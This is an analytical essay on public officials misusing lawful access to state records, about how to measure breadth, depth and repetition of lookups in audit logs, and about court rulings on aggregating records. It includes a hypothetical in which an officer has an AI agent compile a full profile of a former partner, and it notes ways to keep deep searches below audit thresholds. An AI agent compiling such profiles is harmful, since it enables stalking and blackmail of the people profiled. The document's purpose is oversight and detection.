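# Breadth and depth in one official's misuse of state data with AI

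## State records, lawful access and misuse by one official

Governments keep records on almost everyone who lives under them, and many public employees can search those records as part of their jobs. Some also search them for personal reasons. For example, a police officer might check up on an ex-girlfriend, or a tax clerk might open a famous person's tax return. These searches look like ordinary work because the employee uses a genuine login and opens records that the job sometimes requires.

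Two hypothetical police officers use their own passwords to search police records without a work reason. Over a few months, the first looks up thousands of number plates out of curiosity about who drives through town. The second asks an AI tool to compile everything the department can find on a former partner, including where she lives now, where her car has been, when she last called the police and who shares her address. The tool produces a profile, a single account of her life compiled from several sources. A cap on the number of searches would stop the first officer but could easily miss the second.

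### What officials can reach

A lookup is one retrieval of a record about a person, or about their vehicle, phone or address, from a state database. The main national source for US police is the National Crime Information Center, which virtually every criminal justice agency in the country can search. It had more than 17 million active records by late 2020, according to the FBI's page *National Crime Information Center (NCIC)*, and handled 12.6 million transactions a day in 2015, according to an earlier version of the page. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) describes the bureau's systems more generally as holding fingerprints and face images, people's criminal and civil histories, and information about past incidents and about vehicles and property linked to crime. The more sensitive files are restricted, and include those on gangs, threat screening,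 old protection orders and people on supervised release.

Police can see much more than that without a warrant. The campaign group Privacy International studied more than 130 federal lawsuits over police use of databases. It reports in *Dangerous data* that state and federal systems can include driving records and arrests that never led to a conviction. Private companies also sell police search tools that cover people's money, jobs, location, social media, and links to relatives and supposed associates.

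Other officials can see other records about a person, though few can see all of them. Tax staff can open returns and what US law calls return information. The IRS (2026), the federal tax agency, describes this category as very broad, including the names of dependents, the location of a business and whether someone filed. Licensing offices have photographs, addresses and vehicle registrations. Border staff work with records of passports, visas and crossings. Intelligence staff may be able to read intercepted messages or communications data (who contacted whom, and when) under laws such as Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*.

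Plate readers are roadside camera systems that record number plates and let police search where a vehicle has been. A 2014 bill in the California Legislature described the core data as the plate, the date and time, and the coordinates. One private operator, DRN, had more than nine billion plate images, according to *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the States ALPR Law* (2026), a note from the law firm Coblentz. The National Law Review counts at least 16 US states with statutes on these systems.

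An AI agent is a language model that plans and runs a series of searches or other actions to fulfil one request. If the second officer instructed it to, an agent connected to the databases could query each one, match the results to the right woman and write them up. The IRS already lists AI workers among its "personnel", alongside employees and contractors, and holds the people who use them responsible.

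### Why access stays wide

A system that required a supervisor's approval to open any record would be easy to design, but police forces don't want one, for mostly good reasons. The FBI says agencies need timely access to data "wherever and whenever" for stopping and reducing crime. An officer who has just pulled a car over has perhaps a minute to find out whether the driver is wanted or dangerous. Police Chief Magazine's *Inside the FBI/CJIS* describes a traffic encounter in the summer of 2022 in which a man shot an officer dead. The man had a history of violence against police and had threatened to shoot officers, but the national database had no record on him at the time. In that case the record was missing rather than locked, but a record that an officer can't open in time is no more useful than a missing one.

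Even when it isn't urgent, much official work cannot be scheduled. The IRS lists walk-ins and phone calls among the ordinary ways a tax matter reaches an employee, so a clerk cannot know in the morning whose file they will need that afternoon. Agencies can and do limit which systems an employee can use for a given job, but it is much harder to say in advance which people in a system the employee will have reason to look up.

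This is a strong reason to let an officer check a plate or a warrant on the spot, but a weaker one to let the same officer compile a full profile of someone without anyone's approval, since officers rarely need to do that at the roadside.

### Permission and proper reason

When access is wide, permission to use a system is very weak evidence that a particular lookup was proper. The US Supreme Court had to decide how much the difference between having permission and using it properly mattered to one federal crime.

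Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo recorded the request and took the recording to the sheriff's office. The FBI then devised a test in which Albo would offer Van Buren around $5,000 to search the number plate of a woman he had supposedly met at a strip club, saying he wanted to make sure she was not an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the plate from his patrol car with valid credentials, though he knew from his training that the department barred personal use of the database. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

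In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which it defines as using permitted access to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain". The parties disagreed about the word "so". The government took it to include the circumstances of the search, which would mean that an employee could lawfully open a file for a meeting but commit a crime by opening the same file for a private purpose. The majority took "so" to refer only to the use of a computer. On that reading, the test is whether a user is allowed into a given part of the system. Van Buren was, so his motive did not matter. The majority also noted that employers commonly restrict work computers to business use, so the government's reading would make criminals of "millions of otherwise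 law-abiding citizens" for acts such as reading the news at work. The dissent argued that nobody is "entitled" to information without proper grounds for having it, which is probably closer to how most people would judge a police officer who sells a search.

The majority still said that Van Buren had plainly flouted his department's policy. The decision ruled out one federal charge against officials who search where their logins allow, but left other rules in place. Ben Hill County's *Disciplinary Policy* (2023) reminds staff that Georgia has criminal penalties for obtaining or using criminal history records except as the law permits, although a number plate search might fall outside that law.

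Federal tax law, by contrast, makes the reason for a lookup decisive. Under the Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act of 1997, wilful unauthorised inspection of a taxpayer's records is a crime even if the employee passes nothing on. IRS instructions say that a proper lookup starts from an official channel: a case that a manager assigned, a taxpayer's visit or call, official correspondence, or an inquiry into a related case. A favour for a friend at a party does not qualify. Employees may not open the records of spouses, ex-spouses, relatives, friends, neighbours or co-workers, and they may open those of celebrities and politicians only when the work requires it. Under these rules, the second of the two invented officers would commit a violation with his first lookup. The FBI has looser rules for its national index of criminal histories. Users may search it only for an authorised purpose, and must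 give a reason whenever an administrator asks.

Misuse by one official means using permitted access for a private or political end. This excludes an outsider who steals a password and a clerk who mistypes a taxpayer number, an error the IRS treats as inadvertent access and lets staff report on a form. Many of the lawsuits that Privacy International studied also fall outside this definition, because they involved police who arrested or stopped the wrong person after trusting a bad record.

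The distinction between an official's misuse and an agency's own policy matters more, because supervisors and internal auditors can catch an employee who defies the agency but are badly placed to stop the agency itself. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government backed MATRIX, a multi-state programme for pooling data that Privacy International describes as highly controversial in its day. The staff who ran it were doing what their employers wanted. The same is true of staff who pass plate-reader data to another agency on their own agency's behalf. California law forbids public agencies to sell or share such data except with other public agencies, as a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025) explains. If an agency breaks that rule as a matter of policy, the remedy lies with courts and legislators.

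Orders from superiors make it harder to tell authorised access from misuse. A politician might pressure an official to pull a rival's file, and the official might comply in the belief that the instruction authorises it. The IRS addresses a similar situation. When a manager asks an employee to look up a case that is not the employee's, the employee can document the access on a form, but the manager's signature does not make the access authorised. Accessing a file as a private or political favour is still misuse when two people are involved.

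### What an access log holds

Because the login cannot distinguish proper lookups from improper ones, agencies depend on the access log, the record a system keeps of who looked up what, when and for what stated reason. Public.Law's text of *Civil Code section 1798.90.52* requires California's plate-reader logs to include at least the date and time, the plate or other search term, the searcher's username and organisation, and the purpose. Many logs hold less. The standard security control set out in McLennan Community College's *Content of Audit Records* covers the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved, but not the reason for the lookup.

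*What is logging?*, by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a log as a record of the "who, what and when" of an action. British police and other law enforcement bodies must log at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal information. Combination includes collating information and consolidating files, which turns separate records into a profile.

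Suppose the second officer searches for his former partner's car by hand. The log entry might show his username, 2.06 pm, her plate and "follow-up enquiry". A colleague looking for the same car after a hit-and-run could leave an identical entry apart from the username. The log does not record the officer's motive or the fact that he used to live with her.

The ICO's *What can we use logs for?* has an example close to this one, in which an organisation suspects that an employee searched old case files to check on a friend. The logs show who entered the system, when, what information was available and what the employee did there. But the organisation already suspected the employee and knew about the friendship before it checked the logs. Tax investigators in the US also need more than the log. According to the GAO's *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022), a report by Congress's audit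 office, they interview the victims and the employee's supervisor as well as reviewing the list of accesses.

Governments disagree about whether officials should have to record why they consulted or disclosed police data. The EU's directive on police data requires logs from which someone can establish the justification for a consultation or disclosure. Britain had a similar rule until August 2025, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed the words "justification for, and" from the logging duty. The British government argued that someone who misuses records is unlikely to enter an honest reason, and that police systems are hard to adapt to capture one.

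The first argument is correct but incomplete. An investigator can still check a false reason, because "follow-up enquiry" implies a case, and a case leaves paperwork. Rights & Security International, a campaign group, objected to the wider loosening of police data rules in the same legislation, arguing that an officer with access to someone's information could easily stalk or blackmail them.

### Prevention, detection and punishment

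To prevent misuse, an agency has to act before the official sees the record. It can withhold access from staff whose duties do not require it, train the rest, and block certain lookups or require approval for them. It can also tell staff that their use is logged, which the ICO's *Who must keep logs?* advises because it may deter misuse. For the woman in the example, prevention matters far more than any later response, because dismissing her former partner does not make her safe once he has read her new address.

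Detection of misuse starts after an official has looked up a record. According to the GAO, IRS systems send their audit logs to a central store, where analysts search for suspicious access. Colleagues, other officials and members of the public can also report it. Any such arrangement depends on the agency knowing where its records are, and the GAO found that as of December 2022 the IRS's inventory of systems that store taxpayer information was missing seven systems.

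Punishing an official for a lookup requires proof that the official had no proper reason for it and knew this, which the log does not show. Wilful browsing of tax records carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $1,000. The IRS also requires managers to propose removal in every substantiated case, though the deciding official can reduce the penalty. The agency must notify the taxpayer when it proposes discipline or when prosecutors bring charges. Prosecution is rare: the GAO reports that between fiscal years 2012 and 2021 the Department of Justice accepted 35 of the 2,043 referrals that investigators sent it over employees' unauthorised access or disclosure. Employees who are not prosecuted may still lose their jobs, so an official considering a private lookup has much more reason to fear discipline than prosecution.

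## Breadth, depth and volume defined and measured

An auditor can take several counts from an access log, and these counts can change separately. The simplest is the number of entries under an official's name, which is the only number a basic cap on searches uses. The auditor can also count how many people the official looked up, how many kinds of record the official gathered on each person, and how often the official went back to the same record.

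### The four measures

Suppose each log entry gives one person and one kind of record, such as a home address or a vehicle's recent sightings. For one official in one month, write *n*(*p*, *k*) for the number of times the official looked up record *k* of person *p*. Then:

- Volume is the total number of lookups, which is the sum of *n*(*p*, *k*) over every person and every kind of record.
- Breadth is the number of people for whom at least one *n*(*p*, *k*) is above zero.
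- Depth is the number of kinds of record for which *n*(*p*, *k*) is above zero for one particular person. An official has a separate depth for each person searched, and the highest of them is usually the one of interest.
- Repetition is *n*(*p*, *k*) itself, the number of times the official looked up the same record of the same person.

One piece of arithmetic connects them:

volume = breadth × average depth × average repetition

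The average depth covers everyone the official searched for, and the average repetition covers every record the official opened. An official who looks up 10 people, opens three kinds of record on each and opens every record twice makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 lookups.

The number of targets is only one of the three factors that determine how many searches an official makes. An official with a single target can make thousands of lookups by returning to the same record.

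The measures partly depend on one another. An official cannot look up more people than the number of lookups they make, so low volume guarantees low breadth. But it guarantees very little about depth. An official might be able to reach only a dozen or a few dozen kinds of record, so even the fullest possible profile of one person adds few lookups to the total. Breadth and volume can go much higher, since a state database can hold records on millions of people and nothing in principle limits repeated lookups.

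### Three officials with the same ordinary workload

Three invented officials each make 400 proper lookups a month. For simplicity, each proper lookup concerns a different person and a single record. Official A, who is curious about local drivers, also looks up 3,000 number plates belonging to 3,000 other people, each plate once. Official B also looks up 12 kinds of record on a former partner, each once. Official C also looks up one person's plate 2,000 times. The agency reviews anyone who makes more than 1,000 lookups in a month.

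| Official | Lookups | People | Most kinds of record on one person | Most lookups of one record | Share of lookups on the most-searched person | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,400 | 3,400 | 1 | 1 | 0.03% | Yes |
| B | 412 | 401 | 12 | 1 | 2.9% | No |
| C | 2,400 | 401 | 1 | 2,000 | 83% | Yes |

B and C looked up the same number of people, but C made nearly six times as many lookups. B made only 3% more lookups than a colleague who misused no data. If the agency lowered its limit enough to catch B, the limit would be about a dozen lookups above an ordinary month's work.

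C's 2,000 lookups, about 67 a day, can keep revealing new information because a plate-reader record changes whenever the car passes a camera. Looking up the same person's date of birth 2,000 times would produce the same breadth, depth and volume figures but teach C nothing after the first lookup.

Volume and breadth also differ in real logs. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013) covers a website through which police could see driver's licence data. In fiscal year 2012, more than 11,000 law enforcement users made about 3.8 million queries there on more than 1.4 million people, or roughly 2.7 queries for each person searched. The average cannot show whether one officer looked up the same driver three times or three officers looked up that driver once each.

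Every count needs a stated period, as the case of John Hunt, a user of the same database, shows. Hunt was a manager at Minnesota's Department of Natural Resources who oversaw training in how to handle private information. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *DNR manager behind data trolling* (2013), he made about 19,000 queries over nearly five years. While off duty, he made 11,800 of them and viewed the data of 5,000 people without a work reason. The misuse was extensive, but his queries, including the proper ones, averaged only about 330 a month. A limit of 1,000 a month would have flagged him only in months when he searched about three times as much as usual.

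### Concentration, and why it misses official B

Since volume misses B, an auditor might look instead at how far each official concentrates on one person. The simplest measure of concentration is the share of an official's lookups spent on the most-searched person:

concentration = lookups of the most-searched person ÷ volume

Ecologists use the same calculation to measure how much one species dominates a sample. The result for C is 2,000 ÷ 2,400, or about 83%, which is hard to overlook. The result for B is 12 ÷ 412, or 2.9%, because the 12 improper lookups are mixed in with 400 ordinary ones.

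A more elaborate formula doesn't help much. The auditor can square each person's share of the lookups, add up the squares and divide one by the result. This gives the number of people an official would have searched for if the lookups had been spread evenly. The result is 3,400 for A, 312 for B and about 1.4 for C. An official who had looked up some people twice in the course of normal work could easily get the same result as B.

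B's misuse is harder to spot when B also makes many proper lookups. Users of the Minnesota website averaged about 29 queries a month, although police as a whole made far more queries of the same data through other state systems. If B made 30 proper lookups a month instead of 400, the former partner's share of B's lookups would rise from 2.9% to 29%. But an official who rarely searches and is working on one genuine case would show a similar share, so interpreting even the higher figure would require information from outside the log.

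### Counting kinds of record per person

Only depth distinguishes B from A and C. B gathered 12 kinds of record on one person, while A and C gathered no more than one kind on anybody. An auditor who sorted the three officials by their highest depth would find B immediately.

Unfortunately, the same sorting would also pick out detectives. A detective investigating a robbery might need a suspect's address, vehicles, associates, criminal history and so on, and could easily reach 12 kinds of record. If that detective also made 400 other lookups in the month, their row in the table would be identical to B's.

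Other high counts have the same weakness. Dozens of people in Minnesota sued over searches of their records, and some had logs showing hundreds of queries. *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (MPR News, 2016) reports that in September 2016 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of many of these cases because it found no pattern in the logs indicating that the queries were unlawful.

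Counting kinds of record also gives a vehicle's colour the same weight as a home address. In *M-score*, Harel, Elovici and colleagues instead propose scoring the data a user retrieves by how much damage someone could do with it. Most earlier methods looked for unusual queries by examining how the user had written them. According to *OCEAN* (2013), a study of privacy leaks in open government data, M-score has the data's owner give each value a sensitivity between 0 and 1 for a particular context, and an adjustable setting controls how much the size of the retrieved table affects the score. An agency that turned down the effect of size could score B's 12 records above A's 3,000 plates. But if the detective's 12 records were as sensitive as B's, they would get the same score.

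### What counts as one person, one record or one search

All of these measures require a log that identifies the people searched for, but many logs record only what the official typed. If B searches for the former partner by name, plate, phone number and address, the log shows four search terms that could belong to four different people. An auditor who doesn't know that all four refer to the same woman will count B's depth as a little extra breadth.

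US intelligence agencies deal with this problem when they publish figures on Section 702, a law that lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Their staff may search the collected material for Americans, within limits. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the agencies, notes that one American might correspond to 10 search terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses. In its example, six searches use three email addresses, two of which carry the name John Doe. If both belong to the same man, the six searches concern two people.

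The agencies count different units for different purposes. The FBI counts each search term once, no matter how often its staff search for it, who searches or which database they use. Under this rule, the improper lookups in the example count as 3,000 for A, 1 for B (if B used the same name in all 12 databases) and 1 for C. The rule roughly measures breadth and excludes repetition and depth.

When National Security Agency staff search communications data but not the contents of messages, the agency instead counts every search, including repeats. In ODNI's example, searching for one phone number 15 times counts as 15. This rule would give 3,000 for A, 12 for B and 2,000 for C. It measures volume, and B still has by far the lowest figure.

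These rules apply to public statistics, and an agency's own auditors may count in other ways. But the rules affect what an outsider can conclude. The Record, a news site, reports that the FBI's total of distinct search terms fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023. These totals do not show how often the bureau's staff searched for each term.

One request might return an address, a photograph and a driving history on a combined screen, and the system might log it as a single entry. If each record retrieved counts as a lookup, the official has made three. To measure depth, an auditor has to count the records returned, because the number of requests can be much smaller.

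It also matters whether anyone tracks which kinds of record were taken on each person. When a police body in the European Union has a reportable data breach, it must tell the regulator, where possible, the categories and approximate numbers of both the people and the records involved. This is more informative than a single total, but a notice that lists 1,000 people and 12 categories of record could mean that someone took all 12 kinds on everyone, or all 12 on one person and a single record on each of the other 999.

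Depth needs to be measured over a longer period than volume. If B gathers a different kind of record each month for a year, the highest monthly depth is 1, although B holds all 12 kinds at the end. Some of the early records may be out of date by then, but a date of birth or a list of relatives will not be. An auditor would therefore do better to count depth over a year or more, even if the agency sets its volume limit by the month.

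### Cases that are hard to classify

When a celebrity or a crime victim is in the news, many officials may each open the same file once. None of them shows notable breadth, depth or repetition, so a limit on individual users will not catch them. To find them, the auditor has to group the log by the person searched for and count the officials. MPR News reports that in Minnesota, 110 employees of 59 law enforcement agencies searched for one murder victim 158 times in a single month. Some of them were presumably working on the murder, but probably not all 59 agencies were.

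Passport files show a similar pattern over a longer period. In March 2008, after the first report that someone had breached a presidential candidate's passport records, the State Department's inspector general began reviewing who could open such files. About 20,500 people had active accounts. Duda (2008), an assistant inspector general, reported in *Controls and Notification for Access to Passport Records* that users had opened the files of 127 of 150 high-profile people over five and a half years, with 4,148 hits. Seventy-seven users searched one person's records a total of 356 times, according to *Senate Hearing 110-619*.

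That is an average of between four and five searches per user, so some users must have gone back to the file. Some of the searches may have been legitimate, since famous people also renew passports, and Duda made no finding about which were improper. The department had no criteria for deciding whether the rate was too high. The improper searches are best described as many small acts of misuse by separate officials with the same target, each narrow and, as far as the counts show, shallow.

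A search can also run across a huge amount of data in order to find one person. In 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 plate-reader cameras, on 6,809 separate networks, for a woman who officers said had given herself an abortion, as the digital rights group EFF (2025) describes. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety, according to 

*A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* first reported the search. The search's breadth depends on the number of people whose records came back, not on the number of cameras or whether the search was proper. If the officer entered one plate, the breadth was one person.

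EFF notes that the system also lets police search by a vehicle's colour, make and model, without a plate number. Such a search could return the movements of hundreds of drivers, and its breadth would be in the hundreds even if the officer cared about only one of them. Volume can also mislead, because an auditor who added up the entries in every network's log could count one request as 6,809 lookups, which would exceed the 1,000 limit by itself.

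Some searches start broad and become narrow. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, police investigating the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia had a warrant for Google's location data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google held such data on hundreds of millions of users. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the company gave police progressively more information about progressively fewer people, ending with three names. A single figure for the whole operation would not show this change, so the auditor should count each step separately, starting with the people whose data police received at the first step, even though police did not yet know their names.

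Searches of relatives and friends can make a deep interest in one person look like ordinary work. Suppose B never opens the former partner's file, and instead looks up one record each on 12 people around her, such as her mother, her sister and her new neighbours. B's highest depth falls from 12 to 1, and the month looks like 412 unrelated lookups, but B may still learn where she lives and who she spends time with.

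Dorie Jessen, a former emergency call operator in Minnesota, sued Blue Earth County, alleging that her former fiancé, who also worked for the county, had searched for information on her and her family more than 100 times after they separated. The county settled for $77,500 in 2015. An auditor who counted each relative separately would have divided the alleged searches among several people.

The remedy is to treat people who share a household or a family as one target and count the kinds of record across the group. This requires the agency to know who is related to whom, which is itself sensitive information. Detectives also have good reasons to look up a suspect's associates. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor used a much cruder test, looking for users who had searched for people with their own name or surname, or disproportionately for one sex. More than half of all users met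 at least one criterion, so the test could not separate misuse from coincidence without further checks. It would also have missed Jessen's relatives unless they shared a surname with her former fiancé.

Breadth and depth can also occur together. The Austin Daily Herald's *Ex-DNR worker accused of thousands of database snoops* reports that prosecutors accused Hunt, the Minnesota manager, of stockpiling licence photographs, physical descriptions, home addresses and driving records. Almost all of his searches concerned women. Whether this counts as deep depends on whether the auditor treats it all as driver's licence data or as four separate kinds.

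An official who compiled full profiles of 300 people, with 12 kinds of record on each, would add 3,600 lookups to the usual 400 and go far over the limit. But the official could do a good deal of harm before reaching it. An official who makes 400 proper lookups has 600 to spare, enough for 50 full profiles every month.

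## Why a full profile can do more harm than its separate records

According to the aggregation argument, also called the mosaic argument, records about one person reveal more together than they do one at a time. The case for worrying more about official B's 12 records on a former partner than about official A's 3,000 number plates depends on this argument. If the harm of improper lookups simply added up, B's would do much less harm than A's.

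### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises:

1. Most records reveal little on their own.
2. Records about the same person, put together, support conclusions that no single record supports.
3. Those conclusions give whoever holds them power over that person.

Suppose B has four records. The first is the woman's new address. The second is a set of plate-reader sightings of her car, which crosses town at about 9.30 pm from Sunday to Wednesday and returns at about 6.30 am, so she probably works nights. The third is a parking ticket from outside a fertility clinic. The fourth shows a car registered to a man at her address passing a motorway camera at 7.15 on weekday mornings.

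A stranger would learn very little from most of these records separately. Plenty of people work nights, and the ticket may only mean that the car park next door was full. But by combining them, B can infer that from Monday to Thursday she is probably at home, asleep and alone by 8 am. B needs all three of the address, her shifts and the man's commute to work that out. From the ticket, B can also guess that the couple are trying for a child, which she may not have told her family. B could now turn up at her door when she is likely to be alone, or threaten to tell her family about the clinic.

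Several records together can identify an anonymous person even when none of them does so alone. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI profiling from public sources, describes an anonymous user who posts a screenshot about their first paper being accepted at a security conference, with their name hidden. Another post mentions food near campus, and the platform displays the user's city, which has only one university. Anyone can then look for that university in the conference's public list of papers and find the user's name.

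The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of records. Four records on one person make six pairs, and 12 make 66 (*n* records make *n*(*n* − 1)/2). Official A's 3,000 plates make no such pairs, because A holds only one record on each driver. Most pairs are useless, and A might still learn something by comparing drivers, but B gets far more combinations per lookup.

David Sentelle, a US appeals judge, objected in 2010 that an infinite number of parts worth zero still add up to zero. He was discussing a driver's legal expectation of privacy on the highway, which can perhaps be zero. But a record usually contains at least a little information. Someone who knows the first digit of a four-digit alarm code can't switch off the alarm, but has cut the possible codes from 10,000 to 1,000.

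The first premise has important exceptions. If the woman moved to get away from B, her address alone puts her in danger. If the request to Van Buren had been genuine, the one license plate he agreed to look up could have exposed an undercover officer. A deep profile is therefore only one way to do serious harm with few lookups.

Daniel Solove, a US privacy scholar, treats aggregation as a harm in its own right in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). He argues that people reveal facts about themselves in many separate places and expect limits on what anyone will know overall. Someone who combines the facts upsets that expectation and gains power over the people described. He also warns that a compiled profile can misrepresent someone because it takes facts out of context. The woman might have driven a friend to the clinic, but B could act on a wrong guess as readily as on a right one.

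### Compiled records in the US courts

The US Supreme Court accepted a version of the argument that a full profile can do more harm than its separate records in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for the rap sheet (criminal history) of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged links to organised crime. They wanted only matters of public record, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in them.

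The justices called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". They saw a vast difference between what a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. They also read federal law as recognising that the power of a compilation "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". The government's lawyers used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that comes from records being scattered.

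The decision concerned what the FBI must release to the public. Police could still open the same files, which covered more than 24 million people. The case also shows a weakness in measuring depth by counting kinds of record. A rap sheet is already a compilation, so an official who opens one has a depth of 1 but may know a good part of someone's past.

In *US v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to Antoine Jones's Jeep and followed it for four weeks. The majority ruled narrowly that attaching the device was a physical intrusion, but five justices wrote or joined opinions that treated the long tracking itself as a problem. Justice Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Four weeks of constant surveillance would have needed a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually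 important case.

Justice Sotomayor wrote that a record of someone's trips reveals family, political, professional, religious and sexual associations. She added that because such tracking is cheap and secret, it escapes two ordinary checks on police abuse: limited resources and community hostility. Her point applies even more strongly to an official acting alone, who doesn't have to justify a budget or persuade colleagues.

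In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court (2018) considered phone location records that the FBI had obtained while investigating a series of robberies. The records contained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter over 127 days, an average of 101 a day. The Court ruled that obtaining even seven days of such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and so normally needs a warrant.

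Both location cases are about repetition rather than depth, since the police repeatedly collected one kind of record. The cases still support the second premise, because the justices cared about what a long trail shows that a single sighting does not. Neither case settled what happens when someone combines a location trail with tax, licensing and police records. The rulings also mainly restrict how the state obtains information, whereas B is searching records the state already holds.

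### When a collection becomes a search

Orin Kerr, now a law professor at Stanford, named the new approach and became its best-known critic. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) explains that courts had always judged each step of an investigation separately. After *Jones*, they might have to judge a series of steps together, and Kerr argued that they should refuse. Otherwise, courts would need to decide how long is too long, which kinds of surveillance to add together, and what to do about the early steps once a later one makes the series a search. An officer who had lawfully made ten lookups could not easily tell whether an eleventh would turn all of them into a search.

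Justice Scalia made much the same complaint in the majority opinion in *Jones*. Alito had said only that the police "surely" crossed the line before the four-week mark. Scalia asked whether two days of tracking would be too long for a suspected seller of stolen electronics, or six months for a suspected terrorist, if four weeks is too long in a drug case.

License plate readers show how hard the problem is. Kerr's Volokh Conspiracy post *Automated License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory, and the Fourth Amendment* discusses *Commonwealth v. McCarthy*, which he believed was the first appellate ruling on how the Fourth Amendment applies to these systems after *Carpenter*. In that 2020 case, Massachusetts's highest court held that using four cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod was not a search because they revealed too little about a driver. The court added that using enough cameras in enough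 places would be a search, but it did not say how many.

Alito replied that police who are unsure whether they need a warrant can always ask for one. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of lower-court decisions in the Texas Law Review, concludes that since *Carpenter*, judges can draw bright lines by the type of data instead of the amount. This would make the rule much more predictable, but it would help less with a profile that combines a dozen types of data, each permitted on its own.

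The Supreme Court (2026) took a third approach in *Chatrie*, the case about the Virginia credit union robbery. It rejected the government's argument that two hours of phone location data was too little to count as a search, because even a short trail can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. The majority also objected that an exemption for short periods would be hard to define. It asked whether the limit would be two hours or six days, when the clock would reset, and whether parallel state and federal investigations would get double the time. The law firm commentary *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* (Stevens & Lee) suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice, because so little data is now enough to count as a search.

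*Chatrie* does not clearly extend to plate readers. The majority stressed that phones follow people into homes and doctors' offices, while roadside cameras record cars on public roads. Some legal scholars and camera opponents think the ruling could still affect plate readers, according to The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target after Supreme Court reins in location tracking*.

Kerr's objection is strong when judges must decide, years later, whether a prosecution can use its evidence, but much weaker when an agency wants to review deep searches by its own staff. The agency can set an arbitrary threshold for the number of record types, publish it in advance and change it if it works badly. An officer who crosses it by accident spends a few minutes explaining why, and no defendant goes free. Kerr accepted that the concerns behind the theory were legitimate, and Alito thought legislatures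 were better placed than courts to draw detailed lines.

### Breadth and depth in the German judgment

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to addressing the problem of depth in its judgment of 16 February 2023. The case concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link databases and analyse the contents automatically. Hesse already did this with software from the US company Palantir. The police held the data lawfully, so the court had to decide how they could use it.

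The judges held that such analysis can intrude on people's rights separately from the original data collection, because it can produce new knowledge about them. How serious the intrusion is depends on the type and amount of data and on the methods police may use. If it is serious, police may do the analysis only when there is at least a sufficiently specific danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. Both laws failed because they set almost no limits on data or methods. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, under restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

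Under this approach, the analysis is more serious when it affects more people and when it intrudes further on each of them. The judges were concerned that police could draw in many people who had given no cause for it, and that they could compile a nearly complete profile of one person. A search that affects few people can therefore still be grave, but the judges did not say how many shallow searches would be equally grave.

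The case was about what a state may authorise, not about an official who breaks the rules. But the court's reasoning fits B better than the American location cases do, because B also creates new knowledge by joining records the state already has.

### What 60 people thought

Courts and scholars might care more about aggregation than other people do. Chen and colleagues, who also built an AI agent that compiles such profiles, tested this by surveying 60 people. They described six situations, including dating, online gaming, dealings with neighbours and academic evaluation, in which a stranger finds things out about someone. Participants rated how invasive it would be for the stranger to find direct identifiers such as a phone number, to infer facts from a single source, and to draw conclusions by combining several.

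The ratings rose at each step in all six situations, and participants rated combined conclusions as significantly more invasive than inferences from one source. But they disagreed about whether a stranger's systematic profiling of someone from public data is an invasion of privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to the most severe rating.

The survey is modest evidence for the aggregation argument. The researchers recruited participants through institutional mailing lists and academic networks, and most knew language models well. About 69% were men, although the reported gender percentages fit a total of only 55 people, so some may have skipped the question. The combined conclusions were also more intimate than the single facts, so the survey cannot show whether participants disliked the combining itself or what it revealed. The argument is that combining records leads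 to intimate conclusions, so it does not depend on this distinction.

The disagreement over public data probably matters less for state records. Someone who thinks anyone is free to read a university's website may still object to a tax clerk reading a neighbour's tax return, which was never public.

Participants also rated each kind of information separately, from 1 to 7. Health and finances averaged 7.0, location (including home address) 6.9 and contact details 6.8, while professional accomplishments averaged 3.1. These differences support weighting records by sensitivity, as M-score does.

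### Different harms from breadth and depth

A stalker needs to know where one person will be and when. A blackmailer needs to know a secret and who the target wants to keep it from, and these facts usually come from two different kinds of record. Breadth can help either of them find a target, but it is of little use once they have chosen one.

Deep searches can also harm people whom the official never looked up. An official who wants to punish a journalist might compile records of her calls, her movements and the cars parked near hers, and from these identify a source inside the agency. The source could lose their job, and others who hear about it may decide not to talk to reporters. An official could use a profile of a political rival to force the rival out of a race, and voters would lose a candidate without knowing why.

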